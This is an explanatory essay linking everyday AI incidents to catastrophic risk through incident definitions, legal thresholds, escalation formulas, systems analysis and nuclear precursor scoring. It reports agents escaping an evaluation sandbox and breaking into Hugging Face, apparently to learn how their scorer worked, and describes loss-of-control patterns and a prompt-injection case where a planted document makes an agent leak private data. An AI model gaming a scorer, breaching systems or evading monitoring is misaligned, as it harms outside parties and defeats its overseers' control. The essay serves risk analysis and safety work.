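# Linking everyday AI failures to catastrophic risk: escalation models, precursor signals and the institutions that would have to fail

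## What is being linked: failures in use, incidents and catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail in ordinary use, and several organisations keep records of the failures that do harm. Researchers ask whether these everyday failures bear on the chance of a disaster that kills many people, or of one from which humanity never recovers. The answer matters to regulators, who have begun to collect reports of AI incidents partly in the hope of early warning. Researchers disagree about how much warning these reports provide.

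Two large databases record AI incidents, but neither measures how often AI fails. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that relies on press reports and opened in November 2020. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the database's numbering had reached 1,361 by the end of January 2026, after 108 additions in three months. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also draws on news articles and lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards. A single entry can cover many separate harms, and Hoffmann warns that a database that depends on journalists over-represents whatever catches their attention. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cites a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share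 of all AI news.

These thousands of events include no publicly known case of a general-purpose AI model causing death or damage on the scale that recent laws call catastrophic. A count covering all AI might differ, because the databases also hold older algorithms and Hoffmann counts military targeting software among systems that do harm by design. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI is an existential threat and regard it as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity. If so, a long list of accidents is roughly what one would expect from such wide use. California's legislators gave incidents more weight in the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wanted timely reports so that the authorities would learn of emerging risks to public safety.

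### Failures, incidents, hazards and near misses

A deployment failure is an AI system in real use, or with access to real systems, doing something its users or operators did not intend. The term describes behaviour and leaves open whether anyone came to harm. With an incident, harm is the defining feature. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's draft definitions, which rest on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

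- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This is a wide net. A developer who infringes copyright by training a model on protected text has caused an incident before releasing anything.

The definition of an AI hazard has the same wording except that the event "could plausibly lead" to one of the harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with standing conditions such as a flaw in a system's design or training. A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but would have done serious harm had circumstances differed slightly.

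Suppose a health chatbot tells a user to take ten times the correct dose of a heart drug. This is a deployment failure whatever happens next. If a pharmacist catches the error, it is also a near miss and, in the OECD's scheme, a hazard. If the user takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident, and if the user dies, it is a serious incident. The chatbot makes the same error in each case, but the label changes with the outcome, which here depends on whether the pharmacist catches the error.

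Not every incident involves a failure. Hoffmann sorts the database's cases into six mechanisms, and in three of them (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) somebody meant to do harm. An app that generates fake nude images of real people works as its developer intended. Researchers can learn a good deal about malice from the dozens of such cases in the database, but very little about malfunction.

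*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, which the OECD classifies as hazards. Comparing incident counts therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

### From fifty casualties to the end of the human future

Several American states have now set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. California's act applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the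 model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same threshold and list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day. Its definition is virtually identical to California's and New York's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also require developers to report certain lesser events.

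Under this wording, fifty-one serious injuries meet the threshold even if nobody dies. A chatbot that gave wrong doses to hundreds of patients over a year probably would not meet it, because the harm would come from many separate incidents and the chatbot would have done none of the three listed things. Without those legal limits, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Perset and Aranda define an "AI disaster" without a number, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. A handful of deaths in an isolated town might therefore qualify, while sixty in a large city might not.

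Existential catastrophe is a separate category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three forms of it. Extinction means that no humans remain. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, and may even prosper, but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's course and no realistic way of regaining it.

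Evidence that AI could cross the legal threshold is not evidence for any of these. One reason is scale, since fifty people are about one in 160 million of the world's population. Permanence is harder to establish. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility as one of several dimensions of harm, but an existential claim depends mostly on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are dispersed and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. Anyone arguing that it could cause irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, not just why rebuilding would take a long time.

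They write the relation as a sum. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, let E be the occurrence of at least one of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for these terms, but invented ones show how much the first product depends on Q. If P(C) is 1% and Q is 99.9%, the product is 0.001%. If Q is 90%, it is 0.1%, a hundred times larger. A list of chatbot errors doesn't help anyone choose between those two values of Q. C is also far larger than 51 injuries, so an argument that starts from the legal threshold needs another step before the formula applies. The last term covers routes without such a catastrophe, including some versions of the accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society.

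### The claim in four premises

Put in full, the claim that a deployment failure could end in catastrophe has four parts, which follow the division that Sienicki and Sienicki make:

1. A failure starts a harmful process.
2. The process spreads well beyond the place where it began.
3. The safeguards that could have stopped it fail.
4. Recovery fails.

The first three premises are enough for harm at the legal threshold, and sometimes fewer are needed, since a single failure in the wrong place could injure 51 people without spreading. The existential claim depends on the premise about recovery. The events that the premises describe need not happen in the order they are numbered, because a safeguard may have lapsed years before the failure that exposes it.

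Each premise needs its own evidence, and incident records support some premises much better than others. For each case, Hoffmann's analysis reconstructs a "chain of harm", the series of events from the deployment of an AI system to the resulting injury or loss. These chains are good evidence that failures start harmful processes. They also provide some evidence about safeguards, because failures of human oversight are one of the six mechanisms. But each chain stops at the harm that made the event an incident, so it provides little evidence about wider spread or recovery. A sceptic can therefore accept every entry in the database and still reject the claim. Showing that most entries are trivial would not refute the claim either, because one initiating failure would be enough.

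### What a failure reveals and what it causes

Calling an incident a warning can mean two things. On the evidential reading, the failure reveals a cause, such as a flaw in training or a careless operator, that could also produce something worse. A failure can be a warning in this sense even if it was harmless or its effects have been repaired. On the causal reading, the failure itself contributes to the worse outcome, for example by corrupting software that others rely on or using up a safeguard that nobody replaces. Cleaning up after an incident removes its causal contribution but leaves any underlying cause in place.

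On the causal reading, we need evidence of what happened after the chatbot gave the tenfold dose, such as whether the user acted on the figure, or whether it got into a medical record or onto a website that other systems copy from. If the pharmacist caught the mistake and nobody else saw it, the causal chain ended there.

On the evidential reading, investigators would test whether the model repeats the error when the question changes slightly, and check whether other clinics use products with the same model inside. They would also ask how surprising the error is. A failure is strong evidence of a dangerous cause only if it would be much rarer without that cause, and chatbots invent facts so often that one more invention is not surprising. A wrong dose may be good evidence of further medical errors, but it is weak evidence that the model would evade its developer's control, because that takes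 abilities the error does not display. Much of the incident record has this limitation. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and many of the cases involve single-purpose systems that could not do what the catastrophic scenarios require.

A harder case involves agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes how agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The incident comes close to two of the acts on the legal list, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of a developer's control, but its known damage is far below the threshold.

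On the causal reading, the findings are fairly reassuring. Harm could spread from Hugging Face because other people download what it hosts. But according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an account by the security company Recorded Future, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or published software. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

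None of that settles the evidential reading, which depends on why the agents did it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged caution while OpenAI was still investigating. The testers had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse, so the evaluation measured an upper limit rather than the behaviour of a product with its safeguards on, and the account then available came from OpenAI itself. The objection about self-reporting became much weaker in August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, whereas SANS had supposed they were trying to get the answer key.

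The objection about safeguards is better, though it explains only part of what happened. Fewer refusals would explain why the agents were willing to write attack code, but not obviously why they targeted a company that had no part in the test they were trying to pass. If the cause was a drive to get a high score by whatever means worked, agents doing quite different jobs could have it too. Repeating the evaluation with ordinary safeguards on and checking whether agents doing office work show the same interest in the scorer would both help to show whether they do, whereas a further audit of Hugging Face's servers would not.

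## Chains of steps and safeguards: calculating the chance of escalation

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long had to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into smaller events, gives each event a probability and combines the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant. Several groups now apply the method to AI, where it would estimate the chance that a failure spreads and the chance that the safeguards against it fail.

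### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event and splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. In the earlier case of the chatbot that recommends a tenfold dose, the user may or may not check the packet, the pharmacist may or may not question the amount, and an ambulance may or may not arrive in time. Only the path on which all three safeguards fail ends in a death. The analyst assigns a probability to every branch and multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the chance of its outcome.

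A fault tree instead works backward from the accident, known as the top event, to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Logic gates join the failures. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one. For the user to swallow the tenfold dose, the chatbot must give the wrong figure AND the user must trust it AND the pharmacist must miss it. The pharmacist may miss it because of a rushed shift OR because the pharmacy's checking software makes the same error.

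A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, and engineers worry about cut sets that contain few failures. If the pharmacist relies on software built on the same model as the chatbot, a single flaw in that model produces both the wrong figure and the missed check, so only two things have to go wrong for the accident to happen instead of three.

### The escalation formula and common causes

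For a chain with n safeguards, the yearly rate of catastrophes R is:

R = F × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

F is the number of initiating failures a year. The first safeguard fails with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ given that the first has failed, and so on. Most mistakes with the formula come from forgetting that each probability is conditional on all the earlier failures.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg use the same structure on a larger scale in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They divide protection into three layers: prevention, which stops catastrophes from starting; response, which stops them from becoming global; and resilience, which stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each layer fails. Halving any one of them halves the total, so a society that has spent nearly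 everything on prevention may reduce the risk more by spending on the other two. The escalation formula covers prevention and response. Resilience enters afterwards, roughly as the factor 1 − Q in the sum that Sienicki and Sienicki use for existential outcomes.

As an invented example, suppose AI systems produce 1,000 initiating failures a year and four independent safeguards each fail one time in ten. R is then 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 catastrophes a year, which is one a decade.

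Suppose that in one failure per thousand, something disables all four safeguards at once. For example, the monitoring tool, the approval system, the shutdown command and the backups might all depend on the same login service, which goes down. Engineers call this a common cause. It adds 1,000 × 0.001, or one catastrophe a year, raising the total from 0.1 to 1.1. The table follows the 1,000 failures through the safeguards in both versions.

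| Safeguard | Chance of failing, all independent | Failures that get past it | Chance of failing given the earlier failures, with the common cause | Failures that get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 100 | 10.1% | 101 |
| Second | 10% | 10 | 10.9% | 11 |
| Third | 10% | 1 | 18% | 2 |
| Fourth | 10% | 0.1 | 55% | 1.1 |

Overall, the fourth safeguard fails about 10.1% of the time. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would almost certainly be unable to distinguish that from 10%, and would report that all four were sound. But once the first three have failed, the login service is probably down, so the fourth fails more than half the time.

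The common cause also changes which repairs are worth making. Adding a fifth safeguard that fails one time in ten and needs the same login service would lower the total only from 1.1 to 1.01. Giving the original four separate logins instead would bring it back to 0.1. Dependence between safeguards can also lower the risk, since an operator who has just seen one alarm fail may watch the next more closely. But when each safeguard is fairly reliable, even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk.

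### How analysts apply this to AI

To multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain, an analyst must first identify the steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart showing the steps between them. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant expertise, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin therefore uses "hazard" to mean a capability, which differs from the OECD's use of the word.

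Chin deliberately gives no probabilities, because the aim is to find the points where someone could intervene. The weapons pathway also starts with a malicious user and a model that follows instructions, so counting deployment failures would not help estimate how often it begins.

For an AI system that doesn't respect its designers' objectives, Sienicki and Sienicki list the barriers that would have to fail, in a possible order: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and, last, preservation or recovery. They give no probabilities either, and they warn that the order is only illustrative. For example, evaluators may correctly identify a danger and managers may deploy the system anyway. They also warn that several barriers can depend on the same institution, information or technical assumption, as with the login service. Anyone who adds probabilities to their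 sequence would have to estimate that dependence.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls for numerical estimates. Assessors start with a feature of the system, such as a capability, a field of knowledge or a form of access, and trace a path from it to a harm. They also work backwards from harms, so the method resembles an engineer's combined use of event trees and fault trees.

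One example is an AI agent that can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the agent stores it. Later the agent retrieves the document while handling a routine query, follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider.

For each path, the assessor rates the harm on a six-level scale and estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it. A simplified version has three factors:

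P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Assessors place the answer in one of nine likelihood bands. The top band runs from even odds down to one in ten, and the bottom band covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the bands coarse because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. Assessors supply the estimates themselves and may draw on theory, test results, monitoring data and expert opinion.

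If team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the framework uses the highest estimate. The system's overall score is likewise the highest risk level given to any scenario. This prevents an average from hiding a serious danger, but a system with fifty scenarios at that level gets the same score as a system with one, even though the fifty together would be far more likely to end badly. A separate table in the output counts the scenarios, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

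Cybersecurity has better data than most fields. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues (2025) that closely resembles the escalation formula. It combines how often attacks begin, the chance that an attacker completes every step, and the damage if they do. Historical data supply the baseline. Experts, some of them simulated by language models, then estimate a range for how much AI changes each number, using the hacking test scores of the AI model being assessed as a guide. A computer draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

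The escalation formula gives every catastrophe equal weight, whether it injures 51 people or kills five million. Insurers deal with size by adding a second distribution, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from one of their simplest models:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. If catastrophes in the invented example cost $2 billion on average, the expected loss is $0.2 billion a year with independent safeguards and $2.2 billion with the common cause. This basic version assumes a constant rate and independent losses. A flaw in a widely used AI model could violate both assumptions by causing several catastrophes close together.

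Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating cycle to fill in the model. One team writes detailed accounts of imaginary catastrophes, insurance underwriters give each account a probability and a loss, and decision-makers combine the results. Their precedent is the US terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

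The precedent supports only half of the proposal. Insurers in that exercise had to assume the bomb had exploded and estimate what it would cost them, but they did not have to estimate how likely an explosion was. To price an AI catastrophe, underwriters would also need a probability, and they would have no past cases to start from.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Even F is hard to obtain, since the incident databases don't measure how often AI fails.

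The step probabilities come largely from expert judgement, and their errors multiply. In the invented example, without the common cause, each of the four safeguard estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. The true rate could then range from about eight catastrophes a year, if all four estimates are too low, to about one in 800 years, if all four are too high. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, report that few people know both AI and the relevant field of harm well enough to give useful estimates. Language models are cheaper to consult, but then the estimates of AI risk come from the kind of system being assessed.

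In the same workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so one improvement in the AI model raises the probability of several steps at once. Adding detail to a risk model makes the problem worse, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, while ten inputs have forty-five.

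Long chains can also make an outcome look too improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and one of his examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. The product is under 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown unusual strength, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%. With an 80% chance at each stage, the product would have been 26%.

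In an AI example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that an agent evades monitoring, then that it defeats the access controls, then that nobody stops it in time. Each step sounds unlikely when considered alone, but an agent that has already done the first two is either very capable or facing a badly run defence, either of which makes the third more likely. People also tend to leave out other routes to the same outcome, and to avoid probabilities above 90% for steps that deserve them.

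Multiplying the conditional probabilities still gives the correct probability for a chain if each of them is right, and some long chains really are improbable. Anyone who calls the calculation fallacious should be able to say which step's probability is too low or which route is missing.

Vivid stories have the opposite effect. In a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave higher figures, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

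This is a problem for any method that begins with scenario writing, and Carpenter and colleagues want their accounts rich in causal detail. Their remedy is to keep the writers and the underwriters independent. That would stop writers from assessing their own stories, but an underwriter can still find a well-told story too convincing. A better check would be to estimate the probability of a one-line version of the event separately and see whether the detailed version is given a higher one.

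Pathways that nobody has listed are a separate problem, because an estimate of total risk adds up the listed pathways and so counts the others as zero. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may therefore produce only a lower bound. A lower bound can help someone choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing more scenarios moves events out of the last group but doesn't show how many remain. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the missing pathways may be odd, since few people would have listed one in which agents break into an unrelated company to learn how their own test is scored.

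Predictions about AI catastrophes are hard to compare with results because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against flood records, and nuclear regulators can at least score near-accidents by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models side by side and testing how much each answer changes when an input changes. Two models might disagree greatly about yearly damage and still rank the same three safeguards in the same order. Ranking safeguards is the more defensible use of the method at present, because a ranking can be right despite errors that would make the yearly estimate worthless. However, a common cause of failure that every model omits would distort the ranking too.

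### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees and event trees work best when an accident begins with something breaking. Systems theorists object that accidents can also happen when every part works as designed, a point that Charles Perrow's account of "normal accidents" made famous. Suppose a monitor correctly flags an agent's dangerous change to a company's software, but the rules require a manager to confirm the alert before anyone stops the agent. The manager confirms it promptly, but by then the agent has finished. The monitor, the manager and the stop command all worked, but the design left too little time to stop the agent.

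The engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding flaws of this kind. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as layers of control, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. Next, they work out how each command could be unsafe: somebody may fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for the causes, such as late feedback or a controller with a false picture of what is happening below.

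Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop an AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They considered fault and event trees but decided against them because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. They also rejected the numerical approach because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. Two of the four researchers, Fillingham and Kryś, also worked on the workshop paper, so the two papers' doubts about the numbers are not fully independent.

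Carlucci and colleagues based the study's generic developer on the safety frameworks and reports that AI companies publish. They assumed it had reasonable safeguards, including logging, automated monitoring and human review before new code is added.

Their first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks whether a published plan of control is complete. The public documents cover monitoring and access controls in much more detail than who is in charge of them. Four tasks have no named owner: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and using the authority to pause or restrict the AI. The documents name someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have such people without saying so publicly.

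The study used STPA to identify how a stop command could come too late. In one scenario, the safety team correctly sees that it must shut the agent down, but the decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue. The study also compares a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which an agent can act.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a dangerous result. It yielded four patterns:

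- Several controls loosen together over months, as exceptions accumulate and staff remove alerts that never caught anything.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
- Code written by the agent gradually becomes the standard against which reviewers and tests judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

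The loosening of controls is a common-cause failure. In the study's diagram, one policy function sets the developers' coding standards, the agent's restrictions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. If its standards slip, all four safeguards weaken at once, and no single event marks the change. An event tree could include this, or a stop command that arrives too late, but only if the analyst thought of it first. Searching for broken parts is a poor way to find such problems. The systems methods are better at finding them than the escalation formula, but the formula is better at showing how much they would matter if they could be measured.

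Carlucci and colleagues could draw the control structure and identify plausible dangers from public documents, but could not tell whether controls are loosening at any company or how strongly an agent's explanations influence reviewers. FRAM in particular requires observing how people actually work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. The study gives no likelihoods, because estimates based only on the public record would look better founded than they are.

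They lacked fairly mundane data on how long alerts wait before someone acts, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the restrictions are in force and how old those exceptions are. A developer could collect all of this without waiting for an accident. By comparing the waiting times with how fast its agents change code, it could estimate how often a stop command would come too late. At least one factor in the escalation formula would then come from records instead of an expert's guess.

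## Precursors: judging an incident by the safeguards that were left

Nuclear regulators get some of their evidence about rare accidents from less serious events. They score each event by how likely it was to lead to reactor core damage, given everything that had already gone wrong, so an event that hurt nobody can score very high and one that caused a serious injury can score zero.

### What makes an event a precursor

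The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines precursors as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Its committee chose a broad definition to encourage discussion across industries. In a chapter of the same volume, *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, Corcoran (2004) defines a precursor more exactly, as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. He also quotes a definition from the Academy's workshop that ties each precursor to a given accident scenario. Together, these definitions make a precursor an event or condition that contains some, but not all, of the steps of a specified worse accident. Analysts have to specify the accident because an event can contain most of the steps of one accident and none of another.

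Corcoran writes the relation as a rough equation:

worse accident = precursor + aggravating factors − mitigating factors

In the mid-1990s, for example, a steam pipe broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut while the workers were at lunch. The accident would have been worse if people had been standing near the pipe.

A minor accident, one that does little harm, may not be a precursor of anything larger. If a worker breaks a wrist on the stairs of a nuclear plant, the fall isn't a step towards core damage. Serious accidents can be precursors too. In January 2002 a woman died at a Connecticut hospital after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and three days later another woman died in the same operating room in the same way.

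A near miss is a precursor that needed very little more to become an accident. Corcoran's example is running a red light at a busy intersection without hitting anyone. A failed pump with four working spares may be a precursor, but it is not a near miss.

A single precursor can be alarming even if such events are not becoming more frequent, and a rising count can mean only that people are reporting more. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that changes in the number of reports American pilots submit to their voluntary safety reporting system are not reliable evidence of changes in safety.

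Precursors are also ambiguous, as the National Academy of Engineering points out, because each one shows both that something failed and that no accident followed. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, cameras had recorded strikes by loose insulating foam on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA's managers came to see the strikes as normal because every shuttle had survived them. But they could learn little from the number of safe landings about how close any of those strikes had come to piercing a wing, as foam did on Columbia's last flight.

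### How the nuclear programme scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, runs the best-known scoring system, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme almost certainly began in 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, dates it to that summer, and SAI, a contractor that did much of the first study, also gives 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) presents it as a response to two reports, one of which came out in January 1980, but the other had already recommended the work in 1978.

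Scoring begins with the event reports that plants must by law send to the NRC. In recent years a contractor has checked 100 to 200 of these reports a year against a list of criteria, such as the loss of a safety system, and discarded about 85%. An analyst then enters each remaining event into a computer model of the plant, made up of event trees and fault trees.

The analyst marks everything that failed as failed in the model. Everything else keeps its ordinary chance of failing, including equipment that worked during the event, because it might not work next time. The analyst also estimates the chance that the crew could have repaired the fault or found another way to cool the core. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given the event.

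In a simple chain of n safeguards, if the first k have failed, the score is the product of the remaining conditional probabilities:

score = pₖ₊₁ × pₖ₊₂ × … × pₙ

In the earlier invented chain, each of four safeguards fails one time in ten. If the safeguards are independent, an event that defeats only the first scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and an event that defeats the first three scores one in ten. If all four depend on the same login service, as in the earlier example, the scores rise to about 1.1% and 55%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate the less dramatic event's score by a factor of eleven.

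Sometimes a safeguard is found to have been broken, though nothing set off an accident in the meantime. The NRC then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In an invented example, a backup diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. If the fault raised the rate of core damage by 0.00012 a year, a month of it adds 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The analyst would also check whether the other generator was out for maintenance during that month, since even a few days without either could account for most of the increase.

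A broken safeguard counts as a precursor if this increase is at least one in a million. The same threshold applies to events that could start an accident, but the NRC raises it at some plants so that routine reactor shutdowns don't qualify. A significant precursor has a score of at least one in a thousand. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, scores 0.4. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list dates from 2002.

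Analysts in the first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated that a single reactor would suffer severe core damage about once in 430 years of operation. Their estimate for 1980 and 1981 was once in about 6,000 years. Sattison attributes the drop to better equipment, added protection and less coupling between failures. But he warns against reading long-term trends from the programme's reports, because its models and selection rules changed so often. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy, 1996), an outside review, judged the programme useful but asked for more care in interpreting the results.

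### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a false signal cut the water supply to one of the steam generators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Precursor Description and Data*, pressure rose and a relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. But instruments showed the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, filling to its maximum. The reactor seemed to have too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about 25 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at 9% of full power, and its core was undamaged.

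Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also lost its feedwater. As at Davis-Besse, a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer appeared full, and the operators cut back the emergency water. This time the reactor had been running near full power, more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the valve, and part of the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events began almost identically.

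The NRC's record of the Davis-Besse event cites an event report dated October 7, 1977, so the National Academy of Engineering is wrong to say that the plant's managers learned from the event but shared nothing outside the plant. The record's summary lists three corrective actions: monitoring for false signals, planning better alarms and installing a relay that had been missing from the valve's circuit. All three concern equipment, and none deals with why trained operators had misread what was happening, the question that mattered most for other plants.

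Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, did notice the danger. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, warned in an internal memo against stopping the emergency pumps too early. The company did not pass the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Denton (1980), who headed reactor regulation at the NRC, thought in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* that if the NRC had received information as explicit as the memo, his office would have told plants to warn their operators, and that this might have prevented or mitigated the accident.

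Denton called his answer highly subjective. He added that the NRC had paid little attention to operating procedures before the accident and would have given the information a much lower priority if neither the manufacturer nor a plant owner had endorsed it. The memo also wouldn't have prompted action on other errors at Three Mile Island, including the locked-out backup feedwater system.

A score might not have helped much either. The programme did not exist in 1977, and its analysts later scored the Davis-Besse event at one in a thousand, just high enough to count as significant. The NRC's list contains more than two dozen other events from before the accident with the same score or higher, so someone working down it in order of score would have reached Davis-Besse late. One of those events, in April 1978, involved different valves at the reactor that later melted and scored six times as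 high as Davis-Besse.

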